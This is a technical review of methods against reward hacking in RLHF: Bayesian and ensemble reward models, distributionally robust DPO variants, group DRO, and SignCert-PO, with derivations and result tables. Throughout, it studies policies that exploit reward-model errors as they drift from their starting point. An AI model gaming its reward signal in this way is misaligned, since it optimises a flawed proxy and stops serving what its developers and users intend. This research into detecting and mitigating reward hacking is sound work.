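In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured how often a reward model ranked the policy's own responses correctly. Under plain reinforcement learning, the reward model's accuracy fell toward 50%, the same as random guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

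The gap isn't always harmful. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language model with calibrated probabilities judged the answers of the small model Qwen3-1.7B during 100 steps of training. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy throughout. However, the run was short, and the questions had answer keys, so correctness was much better defined than human preference.

Other shifts come from outside the training process. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists three reasons why users' preferences may differ from those in the data: differences between annotators, selection bias and drift over time. These are mostly concept shifts, because people judge the same response differently. The prompts can change too. The penalty in step 3 limits how far the policy moves, but it does not protect against a change in users.

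### Discounting uncertain rewards

A Bayesian reward model gives each response a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single score. This distribution can come from an ensemble of reward models. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) instead uses low-rank adapters, small matrices trained while the large network's weights stay fixed. After ordinary training, a Laplace approximation over the adapters turns each score into a Gaussian centered on that score. The method then subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the score.

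With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the lower-confidence-bound rule ranks responses by $\mu-ks$, where $k\ge0$ sets the degree of caution. Take two responses, the second of an unfamiliar kind:

| Response | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Lower bound, $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Ranking by the mean selects B, but ranking by the lower bound selects A for any $k$ above 0.625. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) proves that the loss from choosing responses this way shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

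The discount does not follow from Bayesian averaging. A Bayesian who wants the highest expected reward picks B, because only the mean matters. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that uncertainty can even raise a reward. One Bayesian reading of RLHF treats $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as a likelihood. Averaging that likelihood over the possible rewards is the same as using the first reward below. An adversary who may change the reward distribution, at a price of $\beta$ per unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence, gives the second:

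$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Bayesian:}\quad &\beta\log\mathbb E\,e^{r/\beta}=\mu+\frac{s^2}{2\beta}\\
\text{worst case:}\quad &-\beta\log\mathbb E\,e^{-r/\beta}=\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}
\end{aligned}
$$

The right-hand sides hold for Gaussian rewards. With $\beta=0.5$, the Bayesian formula gives 2.04 for A and 3.5 for B, while the worst-case formula gives 1.96 and 1.5. So "Bayesian" reward models that discount uncertain responses are hybrids: they use the posterior to measure uncertainty and a worst-case rule to penalize it. The discount makes sense if the posterior mean is least reliable where data are sparsest.

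For an ensemble, the value of the worst-case formula moves from the average score to the lowest as $\beta$ falls. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response at 1 and two score it at −1, for an average of 0.6. At $\beta=0.1$ the exact formula gives −0.84, while the Gaussian version gives −2.6, which is lower than any of the ten scores. No formula helps if all ten models share the same error.

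### Tests of reward uncertainty

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a lower-bound rule without a posterior. Their system writes $N$ answers to each question and submits the one with the highest score. For the penalty, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its prediction error is large on unusual answers, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the answers. The penalty network learned only from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the other two question sets were new to it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at $N=512$:

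| Questions | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K had peaked at 79.3% for a smaller $N$, so sampling more answers lowered it. The new questions were a real shift in prompts, and the penalty helped on them. But on both new sets, ignoring the reward model and submitting the most typical answer worked best.

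Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, used variational inference. Their reward is a sum of non-negative factors, and the prior pushes most of these toward zero. They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B on 40,000 comparisons and measured how often each model picked the preferred response:

| Comparisons | Ordinary | Ensemble | Bayesian |
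|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 68.8 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 72.2 | 83.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.1 | 75.2 |

The data in the last two rows come from other collections, so these rows include a real change of source. With the newer Gemma 2 2B, the gain on HHH-Alignment was only 3.6 points. The sparse factors could explain much of the improvement, since they limit what the reward can depend on. On a test set whose worse responses were deliberately longer, the correlation between reward and length was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.12 for the Bayesian one.

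Duan and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a larger version of their reward model. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of responses and, on average, preferred the trained model's response in 51% of pairs and the original's in 31%. This shows that the training helped, but not that a Bayesian reward model was better than an ordinary one.

The choice of approximation seems to matter less than the network it starts from. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared Monte Carlo dropout, a Laplace approximation on the last layer, and two kinds of ensemble. No method was consistently best. The network's size and earlier training had the largest effect, and methods that left the network fixed did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. The study did not test any of the methods in reinforcement learning.

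### Balls around the preference data

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The best policy in step 3 is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, so one can solve for the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting this into the preference formula gives a loss for each comparison, with $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the other:

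$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

Ordinary DPO is ERM with this loss. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average loss with the worst-case loss over a ball of distributions around the comparison data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) does the same with a total variation ball, to guard against a change in prompts.

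Xu and colleagues' Kullback-Leibler version, KLDPO, gives more weight to comparisons with high losses $\ell_i$, because the adversary chooses weights $p_i$ on $n$ comparisons to maximize $\sum_i p_i\ell_i$, subject to $\sum_i p_i\log(np_i)\le\rho$.

1. Put a price $\tau>0$ on divergence. At the right price, the adversary's weights also maximize $\sum_i p_i\ell_i-\tau\sum_i p_i\log(np_i)$.
2. At the maximum, moving a little weight from one comparison to another gains nothing. The derivative with respect to $p_i$, which is $\ell_i-\tau\log(np_i)-\tau$, must therefore be the same for every $i$.
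3. So $\log(np_i)$ equals $\ell_i/\tau$ plus a constant. Since the weights sum to 1,

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\tau}}.$$

This holds unless the ball is large enough to let all the weight go to the comparison with the highest loss. A larger radius means a lower $\tau$. For losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 and $\tau=0.5$, the weights are 9%, 24% and 67%. KLDPO fixes $\tau$ instead of the radius. Some of the reported runs use $\tau=0.005$. At that value, a comparison with a loss 0.05 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, so by the formula, training depends on very few comparisons at a time.

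Dr.DPO, an earlier method that also uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, instead gives less weight to comparisons with higher losses. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), its weights are proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\tau}$, so the same three losses get 67%, 24% and 9%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives weights that decrease as the loss increases. Dr.DPO assumes that a high-loss comparison is probably mislabeled, while KLDPO assumes that it may represent future users. A developer therefore can't tell from the word "robust" in a method's name whether it protects against mislabeled data or a change in users.

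The Wasserstein version, WDPO, adds a penalty on the slope of the loss with respect to the input. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the distance WDPO relies on may not match what people consider similar. Robustness also slows learning in theory. Xu and colleagues' bound on the error in the policy's parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data rather than four times.

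In their largest experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preferences that a reward model generated for prompts from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. KLDPO scored higher than DPO on IFEval, a test of following instructions (75% against 62%), and on a mathematics test (22% against 3%), but lower on a test of multistep reasoning (36% against 44%). These tests measure general ability, so they provide little evidence about how either method handles a shift in preferences.

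The DPO baseline also looks weak. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same 8B model with plain DPO on different comparisons and got 75.4% on IFEval and 19.5% on the mathematics test, about the same as KLDPO. Xu and colleagues did simulate a shift in smaller experiments, for instance by training on preferences that favored fearful text and testing on ones that favored angry text. Both robust methods held up better than DPO in these experiments.

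### Groups of users and domains of text

A developer who knows which group each comparison comes from can apply group DRO directly. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adds the group to the prompt and minimizes the highest DPO loss of any group. It reports better results for the worst-performing groups than non-robust baselines achieve.

Jian and Yang included this method in a comparison with simulated shifts. They sorted emotional texts into six clusters, which served as groups, and used reward functions in place of people. One test changed only the groups' shares. The other also replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and changed the reward function. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent:

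| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B, group shift | Qwen2.5-0.5B, all shifts | Llama-3.2-1B, group shift | Llama-3.2-1B, all shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2 | 76.4 | 83.4 | 82.6 |
| Dr.DPO | 77.1 | 75.2 | 79.9 | 79.1 |
| WDPO | 78.9 | 78.8 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Group-robust | 76.8 | 76.1 | 83.4 | 82.9 |

Group-robust training made almost no difference, even under the shift it is designed for. WDPO helped the Qwen model and hurt the Llama one. Jian and Yang's own method, TPO, uses a separate radius for each of the groups, prompts and labels, and reached 81.7% and 79.9% on Qwen. Its label component lets the adversary reverse a share $\rho$ of the labels. The training loss is then lowest at a margin of $m=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, where the policy gives the preferred response a probability of $1-\rho$. With $\rho=5\%$, training stops raising this probability at 95%, whereas DPO keeps rewarding larger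 margins.

Developers can also use group DRO much earlier, when they decide how much web text, code or encyclopedia text to train on. *DoReMi* (2023) introduced the following procedure:

1. Train a small reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model while raising the weight of domains with high excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the reference model's, counted as zero for any token where it is negative.
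3. Average the weights over the run and train the large model on the resulting mixture.

The excess loss is an estimate of regret, so a domain that is merely hard to predict doesn't keep gaining weight the way it would under plain group DRO.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tested a new weighting rule of this kind in further training of Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a reduced version of LLaMA2-7B, on the RedPajama text collection. The baseline was the model's existing reweighting method, with all other settings the same. The paper describes the test as preliminary. It measured average accuracy across tasks at several points in training, but not accuracy on the worst domain or under a deliberate shift. Because both methods reweight the domains, the test also can't show whether reweighting beats a fixed mixture.

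### A comparison under reward hacking

The experiment by Ono and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison of Bayesian and worst-case methods. It includes an ensemble of three reward models, which scores each response by the mean of their rewards minus a multiple of the variance, and two worst-case methods. AdvPO, from 2024, uses the most pessimistic reward in a confidence region around a single reward model. SignCert-PO, their own method, considers each response separately.

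SignCert-PO starts from the advantage $A$, a response's reward minus the average for its prompt. Training makes a response more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. Let $h$ be the features on which the reward model's last layer operates, and $\bar h$ their average over the responses to the prompt. The smallest change in that layer's weights that can reverse the sign has size

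$$\Delta=\frac{|A|}{\|h-\bar h\|}.$$

If an adversary can change the weights by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst-case advantage is $(1-\varepsilon/\Delta)A$. Suppose that $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the features lie at a distance of 2 from their average. An advantage of 0.5 then has $\Delta=0.5/2=0.25$ and shrinks to 0.3. An advantage of 0.1 has $\Delta=0.1/2=0.05$ and becomes −0.1, so training makes that response slightly less likely instead of more likely.

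The table shows how often, in percent, a judge preferred the policy's responses to human-written ones. TL;DR is a summarization task, and AlpacaFarm consists of general instructions.

| Task and model | Before RL | Plain RL | Ensemble | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
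| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, plain reinforcement learning made both models worse than before training, and the ensemble largely prevented this. On summarization, the ensemble did worse than plain reinforcement learning every time. SignCert-PO beat plain reinforcement learning in five of the six settings. Another method, which changes how the reward model is trained, did best on TL;DR with Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 78.3%.

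The comparison is not quite fair to the ensemble. Its three reward models were each smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size similar, although larger members did not help on TL;DR with Pythia 1B. Four of the ensemble's six results also come from a single run. The ensemble subtracts a variance penalty, so the table contains no purely Bayesian method.

The policy's drift in this experiment was real, but a larger model took the place of human judges. That model produced the training comparisons and graded the results, and Ono and colleagues used its grades to choose every method's settings. The experiment therefore includes no shift between the preferences used for training and those used for evaluation.

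SignCert-PO seems to work partly by correcting sampling error. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, its lead over plain training was largest when the reward model was trained on 116,000 comparisons, and it narrowed as Ono and colleagues added more. SignCert-PO still needed the penalty for leaving the starting point, since the judge's scores collapsed under both methods with $\beta=0.001$.
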